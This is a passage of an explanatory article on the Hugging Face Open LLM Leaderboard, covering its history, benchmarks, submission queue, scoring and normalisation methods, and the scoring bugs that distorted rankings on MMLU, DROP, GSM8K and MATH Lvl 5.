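# The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard: how it tested and ranked open-weight language models, 2023 to 2025

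## What the leaderboard was, from launch to retirement

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models that Hugging Face ran from 2023 until March 2025. Hugging Face is a company whose website, the Hub, hosts most of the AI models that anyone can download. Hub users could submit a model, and the company's staff ran it through a fixed set of automated tests, using the same code and hardware for every entry, and posted the scores in a table.

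The leaderboard ranked only open-weight models. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts in training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers, so that other people can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model's size is its parameter count, so a "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Training on an enormous body of general text produces a base model, and few organisations can afford to do this. Anyone with a modest budget can then make a fine-tune by training a base model further on a smaller dataset, such as conversations or maths problems. A merge can be cheaper still, since its maker only combines the parameters of several existing models. The leaderboard ranked base models, fine-tunes and merges in the same table.

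The tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. One question from the HellaSwag benchmark describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, then gives four possible continuations. The correct one is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The tester can put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. Researchers call this few-shot testing, and "5-shot" means five examples.

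### An internal comparison that became public

The leaderboard began in 2023, when a Hugging Face team wanted to check and compare the published scores of several models. The team was working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced version 2 in June 2024, describes the comparison as nearly impossible. Developers had published scores without the code that produced them, and had often picked the prompts and settings that suited their own model best. So the team tested a set of reference models itself, with the same questions in the same order.

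Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, who worked on that team, chose the first benchmarks by looking for those used in all the major papers of the time. Clémentine Fourrier, later the lead maintainer, described this in a mid-2024 interview for the Latent Space podcast episode *Benchmarks 201*. The first leaderboard was small, and its creators had evaluated the models by hand. It became so popular with outside users that after a month and a half the company handed it to Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib, to turn a research project into something that could run continuously. Fourrier had joined Hugging Face to work on a different kind of neural network. When that project ended, she took up evaluation, which nobody else on her new team wanted, and spent a month reading the literature.

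The team tested models with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. The tests ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's one research cluster, at the lowest priority, so any research team that needed the machines would displace them. Fourrier told Latent Space that in mid-2024 a 7B model took about two hours to test and a 70B model about twenty, on a machine that rents publicly for around $100 an hour. At that price, testing a 70B model would have cost about $2,000. Hugging Face charged nobody for the tests, and Fourrier thought the company lost little money because the machines would otherwise have been idle.

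The drawback was the wait for testing. Version 1 tested models in order of arrival, and some users submitted many variants at once. In version 2, the maintainers let logged-in users vote on which models to test first, and gave priority to a hand-picked list of models that people were likely to use. Computing capacity still ran short. Around the start of 2025, a user named T145 asked in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* why the table didn't include DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters and one of the most discussed open-weight releases at the time. A maintainer replied that the cluster was full.

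What people wanted from the leaderboard also changed. In autumn 2023, an early contributor to the project wrote in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that an internal evaluation tool had become a way to discover models. The contributor asked how else anyone would find a good model with almost no downloads and an unknown author. The essay was a reply to SemiAnalysis, which had accused Hugging Face of tempting open-source developers into building models that scored well but were useless in practice. The contributor granted that the tests were imperfect but held that small companies and independent developers used the leaderboard as a starting point and then did their own testing. According to Fourrier, startups sometimes wrote to thank the team because a high rank had brought them a round of funding.

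### Version 1 and version 2

Version 1 opened with four multiple-choice benchmarks. In autumn 2023 the maintainers added three more, mainly because users had asked for mathematics and because the first four tested mostly knowledge.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Added |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | At launch |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a described scene | At launch |
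| MMLU | Answer knowledge questions across many subjects | At launch |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite a common falsehood, without repeating it | At launch |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two words fills a blank, where the wrong word changes the sense of the sentence | Autumn 2023 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school maths problems | Autumn 2023 |
| DROP | Read a Wikipedia paragraph and find the answer by counting, sorting or arithmetic | Autumn 2023 |

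When the maintainers added new tests, they had to rerun every earlier entry. Fourrier (2023), in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, put the work at more than 2,000 models and a year of GPU time, summed across all the chips. The ranking of base models hardly changed under the new tests, but many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more changed places. The maintainers later withdrew DROP, one of the new tests, because its scoring code was faulty.

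By the middle of 2024 the remaining six benchmarks had become less useful. Hugging Face's first complaint in its announcement was that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so those tests no longer told good models apart. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, meaning they had trained on test questions or close copies of them. GSM8K and TruthfulQA were the most affected, because datasets that people used for fine-tuning included material from both. Independent groups had also found errors in MMLU's answer key. As Fourrier pointed out to Latent Space, people who are marked wrong on such a question have often given the correct answer, so a model that outscores them has learned to predict the mistake.

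In June 2024 Hugging Face therefore replaced the whole set with six harder benchmarks and started a new table, keeping the old one as an archive. The best model at launch, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43 out of 100. Nobody on the team expected the new tests to stay difficult for long, and when asked, Fourrier said there would be a version 3 once models caught up.

### How many people, how many models

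Hugging Face counted more than 2 million unique visitors in the ten months before June 2024, and about 300,000 people a month who used the leaderboard, submitted models to it or joined its discussions. Although updates had already stopped, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the leaderboard as one of the field's most widely cited benchmarking resources and includes it in an analysis of how benchmarks treat "I don't know" answers.

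The number of models is harder to pin down because published figures differ by date and by what they count. There were over 2,000 in autumn 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford thesis based on the leaderboard's data, cites an earlier study that found 3,862 on 8 March 2024. When version 1 closed that June, Hugging Face gave both 7,400 and "more than 7500" in the same announcement. The main table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows. The corresponding table for version 2, on the Hugging Face evaluation team's *OpenEvals* page, has about 4,580.

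The two tables together have roughly 11,840 rows, which fits the total of "over 11K models" on the team's page and the 11,000 that Fourrier gives on her own website. That total is best read as a count of entries. Well-known models such as Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct appeared in both versions, and some models had several rows in one table because their owners had submitted them at different numerical precisions, so the number of distinct models must be somewhat lower. In *Panorama of LM evaluations*, a set of slides from that spring, Fourrier (2025) put the total at 13,000, which the surviving tables do not support. That figure may include runs that never reached the tables, or it may be a loose rounding.

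### The retirement

Hugging Face never released a version 3 of the leaderboard. Kearns reports that it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 because the maintainers considered the tests obsolete for the models then coming out. Some of these were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and others were agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Fourrier's slides from the same spring list reasoning models and chat models among the things whose real-life use automatic benchmarks measure badly. In May, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a conference in London that the old academic knowledge tests were "mostly all saturated" (Nolan, 2025, *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race*, *Fortune*). Wolf was talking about benchmarks in general and did not mention the leaderboard.

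The day after submissions closed, a Hugging Face employee who posts as burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead, 'ascended to a higher plane'" and recommended several specialised rankings in its place. These included Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models by votes from people who compare their answers; GAIA, which tests agents; and rankings for vision models and the reward models that developers use in training. The employee thought it healthier for many groups to share the work than for everyone to rely on one company.

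One user objected at length in the replies that the other rankings held mostly the big providers' own models, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard had taken everyone's, and small developers had often come out on top. Without it, the user said, they had nothing to measure themselves against. The user wanted to keep it alive by changing the test sets every few months and moving the largest models, which cost the most to run, to a separate ranking that charged a fee. The reply is weak evidence of what users in general thought, because it came from one angry person who also felt that their own model had gone unrecognised. But the user was right about the loss to small developers. Chatbot Arena listed far fewer models, and an unknown developer with a new 7B fine-tune had lost the only prominent place that would test it for free.

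The results tables for both versions are still online, and the version 1 archive holds 7,059 datasets, nearly every one containing the detailed results of one model. Hugging Face lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, and its 2026 documentation, *Leaderboards and Evaluations*, says that it "was a project" of the company's team. An older Hugging Face page, *Leaderboards documentation*, still recommends it as the way to find the best base model in English, although it includes no model newer than March 2025.

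### Community Evals

On 4 February 2026, Hugging Face launched a very different replacement, for which it did not offer to run the tests itself. In the post introducing it, *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that papers, model pages and evaluation platforms reported different scores for the same model, with no common source to settle the differences. A similar problem had prompted the leaderboard three years earlier.

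Under the new system, each benchmark has its own ranking on the page of the dataset that contains its questions. The dataset's owner adds a file that specifies how to run the test. A model's score is stored in a small text file in the model's own folder on the Hub. The file names the benchmark and gives the result, and may also include a date, a link to the evidence and a note on the setup. The Hub builds the rankings from these files. Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request, a public suggestion to change the folder's contents. The score then counts in the ranking with a "community" badge, without the model author's approval. But the author can close the request and hide the result, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* noted.

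A second, stricter badge, "verified", requires a cryptographic token proving that the test ran on Hugging Face's own job service with Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation program, according to Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*. The badge is optional, so a ranking can place a verified run next to a number copied from a press release.

On the old leaderboard, one team ran one version of one program on every model, so a gap between two scores could not come from two developers having prompted their models differently. But a bug in the team's code could affect thousands of scores, and when the cluster was full, nobody got a score. Community Evals removes this bottleneck because anyone can produce a score, and a small developer can get into a ranking again by paying for its own testing. However, two neighbouring rows may now come from different setups. Submitters can add a note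 about their setup, but they don't have to. The documentation gives the example of a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with a note that the model had no tools to help it.

There is no official overall ranking either. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* points developers to a combined file of scores from several benchmarks, which they can use to build their own ranking. The system was still in beta in 2026, with a short list of approved benchmarks. Open reporting lets readers see who ran which test, when and how. Hugging Face conceded in the February post that this will not end saturation or stop developers from training on test questions.

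## How a model was tested, scored and ranked

### Submission and the queue

To enter a model, a user filled in a form on the leaderboard's page, choosing the commit (the exact saved version of the model's files) and the numerical precision (the number of bits that store each parameter). Using fewer bits saves memory but can make a model worse, and some users submitted the same model at 16 and at 4 bits to see how much it lost. The model had to work with a stable release of transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ* for version 1, the company did not want to run arbitrary code on its cluster. The *FAQ* also gave two practical reasons for leaving out closed commercial models: their owners can change them at any time, and nobody else can run them on the same machines as the rest.

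Each submission had a public request file, where the submitter could check whether the model was still waiting or had failed. Most failures came from corrupted files or wrong settings. If Hugging Face had caused the failure, the maintainers ran the model again.

While version 1 still tested models in order of arrival, a user, zed9h, in *[feature request] prioritize the queue (by user voting?)*, suggested letting people vote on which should go first. Someone in the same thread counted 407 models waiting or running and about seven finished per day, which meant a wait of about two months for the last in line. A maintainer turned the idea down because the team had since sped up its system and caught up.

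Version 2 introduced voting, when the queue had become a problem again. In the code change *voting-system-update*, the maintainer alozowski first proposed an automatic vote for people who submitted their own model or their organisation's. The team settled on a simpler rule that counted every submission as one vote. A hand-picked list called "maintainer's choice" also had priority, and it covered large companies, startups, research collectives and some individual users. Hugging Face said it might put a model with an extremely high number of votes ahead of the company's own jobs when the cluster was full.

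### The run and its records

The maintainers pinned the harness, which means they kept using one fixed copy while EleutherAI continued to develop it. One of them told a user in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository* that version 1 ran on the copy whose identifier begins b281b09. Pinning kept old and new entries comparable. But the harness changed a good deal over the following year, and people who tested a model themselves with a newer release got scores that did not match the leaderboard's.

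For version 2, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote the leaderboard's settings into the harness as a group of tasks that anyone could run with one command. EleutherAI's guide to these tasks, *Leaderboard evaluations*, describes the aim as a set of tests that stays the same over time. Scores still varied slightly with the batch size, the number of questions processed at once, according to *About*, Hugging Face's documentation page for version 2.

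When a run finished, Hugging Face published the model's total scores and a separate dataset with its result on each question. Readers who doubted a score could check the model's answers, and researchers could reuse the answers without running the models again. For example, Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, part of a database of test results, uses 150 models' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions from version 1 of the leaderboard.

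### Two ways to score an answer

One MMLU question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The four options are "via protein transporters called GLUT4" (the correct answer), "only in the presence of insulin", "via hexokinase" and one about acid transporters. The harness can determine a model's answer in two ways, and the same model can get the question right or wrong depending on the method.

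Both rely on how a language model works. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In log-likelihood scoring, the harness adds one of the options to the end of the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of that option. It takes the logarithm of each probability and adds them up:

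score(answer) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids numbers too small for a computer to handle well. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero. The harness scores all four options this way and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer, without having the model write any text.

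The sum puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token usually lowers it. Suppose, with invented figures, that "via hexokinase" scores −7 and the GLUT4 answer scores −11. The model has then picked hexokinase, which is wrong. Dividing each score by the answer's length in characters, 14 for hexokinase and 37 for GLUT4, gives −0.50 and −0.30, so the correct GLUT4 answer now scores higher. The harness reports accuracy both ways, as "acc" without the division and "acc_norm" with it.

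EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains why the harness doesn't divide by the number of tokens. Models cut text into tokens differently, so two models that found every sentence equally likely could still get different scores. The harness officially divides by the number of bytes, but *Beyond Metrics* (2024), a comparison of evaluation programs, found that the code actually counts characters. The two counts are the same for plain English text. More seriously, Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the division often over-corrects and favours long answers instead.

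The tester also has to decide which text to score. The harness can show the model only the question and compare the probabilities of the options' full wording, or it can list the options in the prompt with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tried both methods on the harder ARC questions, without solved examples, in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Mistral-7B rose from 50% with full wording to 72% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The gap between the two models, which are the same size, grew from ten points to more than 46.

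In generative scoring, the model writes its answer. The harness sends the prompt, adds the model's chosen token to the end, and repeats this until the model reaches a stopping point. A small program then searches the text for an answer in the expected form, such as a letter or a number, and compares it with the correct one. A model that answers the GLUT4 question correctly in a full sentence can fail if the program searches for the letter A. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a model that ranks the right letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote". That model gets the point under log-likelihood scoring but not under generative scoring.

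Log-likelihood scoring therefore favours base models and small or weak ones, which may give the right answer the highest probability but be unable to write it out properly. Hugging Face wondered whether it helped the weaker models too much. Researchers still use it for base models. For example, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (October 2026) used the harness to compute the log-likelihood of every option in its multiple-choice tests. Generative scoring suits models trained to follow instructions, and it is closer to how people use them. But Biderman and colleagues point out that without the model's full output, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format. Generative scoring doesn't always favour chat models either. On MATH Lvl 5, Hugging Face saw some of them score well below their base models, apparently because they wrote too much.

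### The benchmarks and their settings

Hugging Face chose six benchmarks for version 2. It looked for good-quality questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, reliable scoring, and tests of skills that users cared about.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. It has about 500 prompts, some with several instructions. The program checks only whether the response follows the instructions, not how well it is written, so scoring is strict and takes little compute. Hugging Face wanted to test the instruction-following that people expect from a chat model.

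BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, collects tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human. They include evaluating logical expressions, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Version 2 of the leaderboard used 24 subtasks, with two to nineteen options per question. The maintainers chose BBH partly because its scores tended to agree with people's preferences between models.

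MATH Lvl 5 contains only the hardest level of a collection of 12,500 high-school competition math problems. The model writes out a solution. The harness then extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the correct one.

GPQA has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. In its creators' tests, experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. A large part of GPQA's appeal was that its creators restrict access to the questions to keep them out of training data.

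MuSR, short for Multistep Soft Reasoning, tests models on computer-generated stories of about 1,000 words. The model has to name a murderer, work out where someone would look for an object, or assign people to teams. Few models did better than chance when Hugging Face adopted it, and the best could process at least 10,000 tokens of text at once.

MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU with up to ten answer options instead of four, more questions that need reasoning, and fewer errors. It is also less sensitive to prompt wording. In tests with 24 prompt styles, scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4–5% on MMLU.

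The table sets these beside the six benchmarks that version 1 ended with.

| Version | Benchmark | Solved examples in the prompt | Scoring method | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | 25 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| 1 | HellaSwag | 10 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| 1 | MMLU | 5 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | 0 | Log-likelihood | Share of probability on the true answers |
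| 1 | Winogrande | 5 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy |
| 1 | GSM8K | 5 | Generative | Accuracy of the final number |
| 2 | IFEval | 0 | Generative | Instructions followed |
| 2 | BBH | 3 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| 2 | MATH Lvl 5 | 4 | Generative | Exact match with the correct answer |
| 2 | GPQA | 0 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| 2 | MuSR | 0 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
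| 2 | MMLU-Pro | 5 | Log-likelihood | Accuracy |

Four of version 2's six benchmarks used log-likelihood scoring, which leaves a model no room to write out its working, even though these tests were chosen to measure reasoning. The BBH paper had found that prompting without written-out reasoning substantially underestimates what models can do, and the MMLU-Pro paper also reported better results when models reasoned first. The scores on these four tests therefore show how well a model answers immediately. A reasoning model could benefit from its long working only on the other two, IFEval and MATH Lvl 5.

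### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A chat template adds these markers to a prompt. Version 1 sent every model plain text, so it tested chat models in a different format from the one used in their training. Many users asked for templates, and Hugging Face added them to the harness for version 2. With the template on, the harness could also present the solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

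The submission form turned the template on by default for chat models, but the submitter could turn it off. A wrong choice could greatly lower a model's scores. In July 2024, pankajmathur complained in *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues* that someone else had submitted orca_mini_v6_8b with the template on. The model scored 1.38 on MMLU-Pro on the leaderboard's scale, where guessing gives 0. When pankajmathur ran the test without the template, the model answered 35.6% of the questions correctly, which would be about 28.5 on that scale.

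A maintainer replied that pankajmathur's command lacked the option for presenting examples as conversation turns. That can't account for the whole gap, because IFEval uses no examples, and the model still scored only 1.11 on it, compared with about 39 in its owner's run. The template is the more likely cause. The maintainers nevertheless refused to correct the settings of finished runs, and a resubmitted model lost its votes. They wanted people to submit carefully to avoid wasting computing time, but in this case someone other than the model's owner had made the mistake. Pankajmathur suggested asking a model's author to confirm the settings before each run. The maintainers liked the idea and also considered letting people submit only their own models.

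### From raw scores to a rank

Version 1 averaged raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. The trouble with this is that a model guessing at random gets 50% on a test with two options per question and 10% on a test with ten. Version 2 rescaled the scores so that guessing gave 0 and a perfect result gave 100:

normalised = 100 × max(0, raw − guess) / (1 − guess)

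Here "raw" is the fraction of questions the model got right, and "guess" is the fraction it would get right by chance. A raw score below chance counts as 0. For tests without answer options, such as MATH Lvl 5, "guess" is 0 and the score doesn't change.

Some benchmarks have parts with different numbers of answer options. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer said to normalise each part separately and then take the average. MuSR has murder mysteries with two options, object questions with five and team questions with three. One model, discussed in *How the scores are calculated*, got 52.8%, 30.1% and 22.0% on these. Its normalised scores are 5.6, 12.6 and 0, which average 6.1. A maintainer's sample code in the same discussion gave 34.96% because it averaged the raw scores and skipped the normalising described in the reply.

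Averaging the parts before normalising would give this model 0.8 instead of 6.1, because its poor result on the team questions would cancel most of its gains elsewhere. Setting each part's minimum at 0 removes that penalty. It also means that a model that guesses throughout can score slightly above 0, because its unlucky results are raised to 0 and no longer offset its lucky ones.

The scores of Meta's base model Llama-2-7b illustrate the whole calculation. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, the user schnell18 posted the model's raw results next to the published ones.

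| Benchmark | How the score comes about | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Mean of 18.48 and 31.89 | 25.19 |
| BBH | Mean of 24 normalised subtasks | 10.35 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Exact matches, no adjustment for guessing | 1.21 |
| GPQA | Normalised with a guessing rate of 25% | 2.24 |
| MuSR | Mean of three normalised subtasks | 3.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 × (0.1861 − 0.10) / 0.90 | 9.57 |
| **Average** | 52.32 / 6 | **8.72** |

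The harness reports two raw scores for IFEval: the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction (18.48%) and the share of individual instructions it followed (31.89%). The documentation listed both without explaining how to combine them, and another user worked out that the published number was their mean. IFEval accounted for almost half of this model's total.

When schnell18 averaged the normalised subtask scores, the results matched the published scores exactly for BBH and MuSR, but not for GPQA (1.84) or MATH Lvl 5 (1.33). The leaderboard probably pooled all the questions in each of those two benchmarks, which gave larger subtasks more weight. Ilyasch2 had already found that treating GPQA as a single test gave the right result.

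Anyone who ran lm-eval-harness themselves got raw scores and had to normalise them to compare them with the leaderboard's. A maintainer explained in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?* that the leaderboard normalised scores only when preparing the table. Users could also display raw scores in the table, but the leaderboard ranked models by their average normalised score.

Normalising can reverse a ranking. Hugging Face's announcement of version 2 gives the example of two models that take a generative test and a test with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages, A wins by 26 to 25. Chance on the two-option test is 50, so normalising turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40, which is below chance, into 0. The normalised averages are 2 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. The announcement also ranks B first, but it incorrectly gives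 the normalised scores as 0 for A's 52 and about 1 for B's 40.

For MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's formula assumed that guessing gets 10% of questions right, which is slightly too low. ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% of the questions have ten options. The other 17% have between three and nine, so the true rate is between 10.2% and 14.0%, depending on how many options each has. A model that only guessed would therefore score between 0.2 and 4.4 instead of 0. Using the true overall rate would not change the ranking on MMLU-Pro itself, since every model answered the same questions. But the error raised the averages of weak models more than those of strong ones.

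A maintainer agreed that the figure was right and said the team had assumed ten options for every question for consistency. Ekurtic proposed grouping the questions by number of options, normalising each group and averaging the results. The maintainer liked this and thought it could go into the next release. Ekurtic offered to write the code, but the normalising program was private, so the maintainers supplied a notebook with the calculation. They later closed the discussion for inactivity. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt found the same problem in MuSR, where the leaderboard assumed five options for object placement questions that have two to five. The team replied that it might make the figure more precise in the future.

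## Errors in the scoring code and how they changed the rankings

Using the wrong guessing rate for MMLU-Pro shifted scores by a few points at most. Faults in the code that prompted the models and read their answers affected scores far more. Users reported problems with four benchmarks, and on each of them some good models scored much lower than they should have.

### Three programs for MMLU

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. In the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed how the harness split the prompt and answer into tokens, which seemed to hurt only LLaMA models. With a later copy of the harness, these models gained about five points on average.

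Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs: the harness, the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford. All three used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt, but the prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject such as US foreign policy, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness wrote "Question:" before the question, and the harness also wrote "Choices:" before the options.

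The programs differed more in what they counted as an answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM had the model write its answer and accepted only the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "D. It reduced global use of the US dollar".

| Model | Harness | HELM | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
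| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2% | 33.9% | 35.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 35.0% | 27.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3% | 25.6% | 26.2% |

Falcon-40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, came first on the harness but third on the original code, behind a LLaMA model with ten billion fewer parameters. The harness also narrowed the gaps between models. Compared with the original code, its scores were up to 15 points lower for the strong LLaMA models and seven to ten points higher for weak models that had been close to guessing. Scores from HELM and the original code never differed by more than 2.4 points, even though HELM was the only one of the three that had the models generate text.

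Volunteers changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face re-ran every model. The company's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the token problem and how much from scoring whole answers. The fix made the leaderboard's scores comparable with published ones. Hugging Face left open whether comparing letters is the best way to measure knowledge, calling it a tricky question.

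### Why most models failed DROP

Following the original code caused the problem with DROP. Three weeks after adding the test, the maintainers saw that most models scored below 10 out of 100. They had expected models with high averages on the older benchmarks to do well on DROP too, but only a few did.

DROP's main score, called F1, measures how far the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct one, so extra words lower it. Before comparing them, the program puts both answers into a standard form. In Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive*, the example is a question whose correct answer is 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then the start of an invented new passage about a census. The program processed this as follows:

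1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. It did not split at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon after "Passage".
3. It rewrote every piece that it could read as a number. The correct answer became "10.0", but the model's "10" still had a word attached and stayed as it was.
4. It replaced the line breaks with spaces, which finally separated "10" from "Passage".

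The program then compared "10" with "10.0", found no match and gave the model no credit.

A team from Zeno, which made a tool for exploring model outputs, examined the answers of five models and also found that none had got a single decimal answer right. The harness stopped each answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 was cut to 12. The same rule hurt good models that copied the layout of the solved examples. After the answer, they began a new line and made up another passage, and the extra words before the first full stop lowered their F1.

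As a test, the maintainers cut the saved answers at the first line break and scored them again. DROP scores then rose and fell with the models' other scores, as expected. But this couldn't restore the missing digits in decimal answers, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the examples. It said the whole autumn update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP, compared with the one year given in its earlier announcement.

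EleutherAI's developers confirmed that the harness followed the official DROP code very closely. Fixing the scoring would therefore have meant writing a new version of it, and Hugging Face removed the test instead.

### The colon in GSM8K

GSM8K joined the leaderboard at the same time as DROP and had a similar fault, which remained until version 2. The harness cut off each answer at the first colon. In an example from *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a model had to average three typing speeds. It wrote that it would add them and divide by 3, then wrote a colon and a calculation that gave the correct answer, 52. The harness discarded the calculation and marked the model wrong.

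The rule penalised models that explained their working in full sentences. ArkaAbacus removed the colon from the list of stopping points, retested two models and reported the results in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tune of Llama 3, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. Since version 1 averaged six benchmarks, the fault had lowered Llama's overall score by about 0.9 points and Smaug's by about 3.5. ArkaAbacus seems to have worked for Smaug's developer, Abacus AI, and so had an interest in the result, but the maintainers agreed that the fault was real.

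Hugging Face already knew about the scoring error, but it had frozen the evaluation harness and lacked the computing power to re-run the leaderboard's 6,000-plus models. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of such errors. Hugging Face found that these models did quite well on the maths test in version 2 of the leaderboard.

### Correct answers rejected on MATH Lvl 5

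The new maths test, MATH Lvl 5, soon produced strange scores too. In July 2024, invalid-access asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had only 2.72 points. In September, SandInTheDunes pointed out in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* a large gap between Alibaba's chat model and its base model.

The maintainers replied that these models were ignoring the format in the solved examples. A model that solved the problem got no credit unless it ended with a sentence giving its final answer and adding "I hope it is correct." The maintainers defended this rule by saying that people often want a model to follow examples, for instance when it has to write data in a set format. In October, a maintainer replied to ChuckMcSneed in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the test measured both maths and learning from examples,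 but that the team might loosen the rule.

Following a format is a useful skill, but the leaderboard already tested it with IFEval. Anyone using the maths column to find a model that was good at maths would have been misled. Hugging Face also misread the column when it launched version 2, taking the low scores of some chat models as a sign that chat training could damage mathematical ability.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the scoring code with Math-Verify, its own program for checking maths answers. The company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each stage of the old process. The first stage was extraction, or finding the answer in the text. A model that ended with "So it's" and the fraction 1/9 got no credit because the code found no answer. The second stage, parsing, turned the answer into a mathematical expression, but the old code read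 the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. The last stage was comparison with the correct answer, where "k = 1" did not match "1".

Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models. On average they gained 4.66 points, or 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices, which the old code handled badly. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their final answer in a box, using a standard command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the old code couldn't read these boxed answers.

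A gain of 4.66 points on one of six benchmarks raises a model's overall average by less than 0.8 points, but the gains varied so much between models that some moved up 200 places or more. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths ranking, while the top four in the overall ranking did not change.

The corrected scores came only four weeks before the leaderboard stopped taking submissions. They were also hard to reproduce. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the leaderboard's maths test on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct with the latest public harness and couldn't get the published result, probably because Hugging Face had changed its own scoring code before the public harness had the same change.

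Better scoring code can't undo all the effects of a required answer format. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues asked four Qwen3 models to end with "Answer:" instead of their usual box. Their scores on a set of 500 maths problems fell by 20 to 42 points. In 18% of its attempts across three maths tests, the smallest model put a correct answer in a box, where the scoring code missed it. But even after the team counted such answers as correct, all four models did worse than when they could use the box, so the unfamiliar instruction seems to have made them worse at the maths itself.

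### Finding such faults earlier

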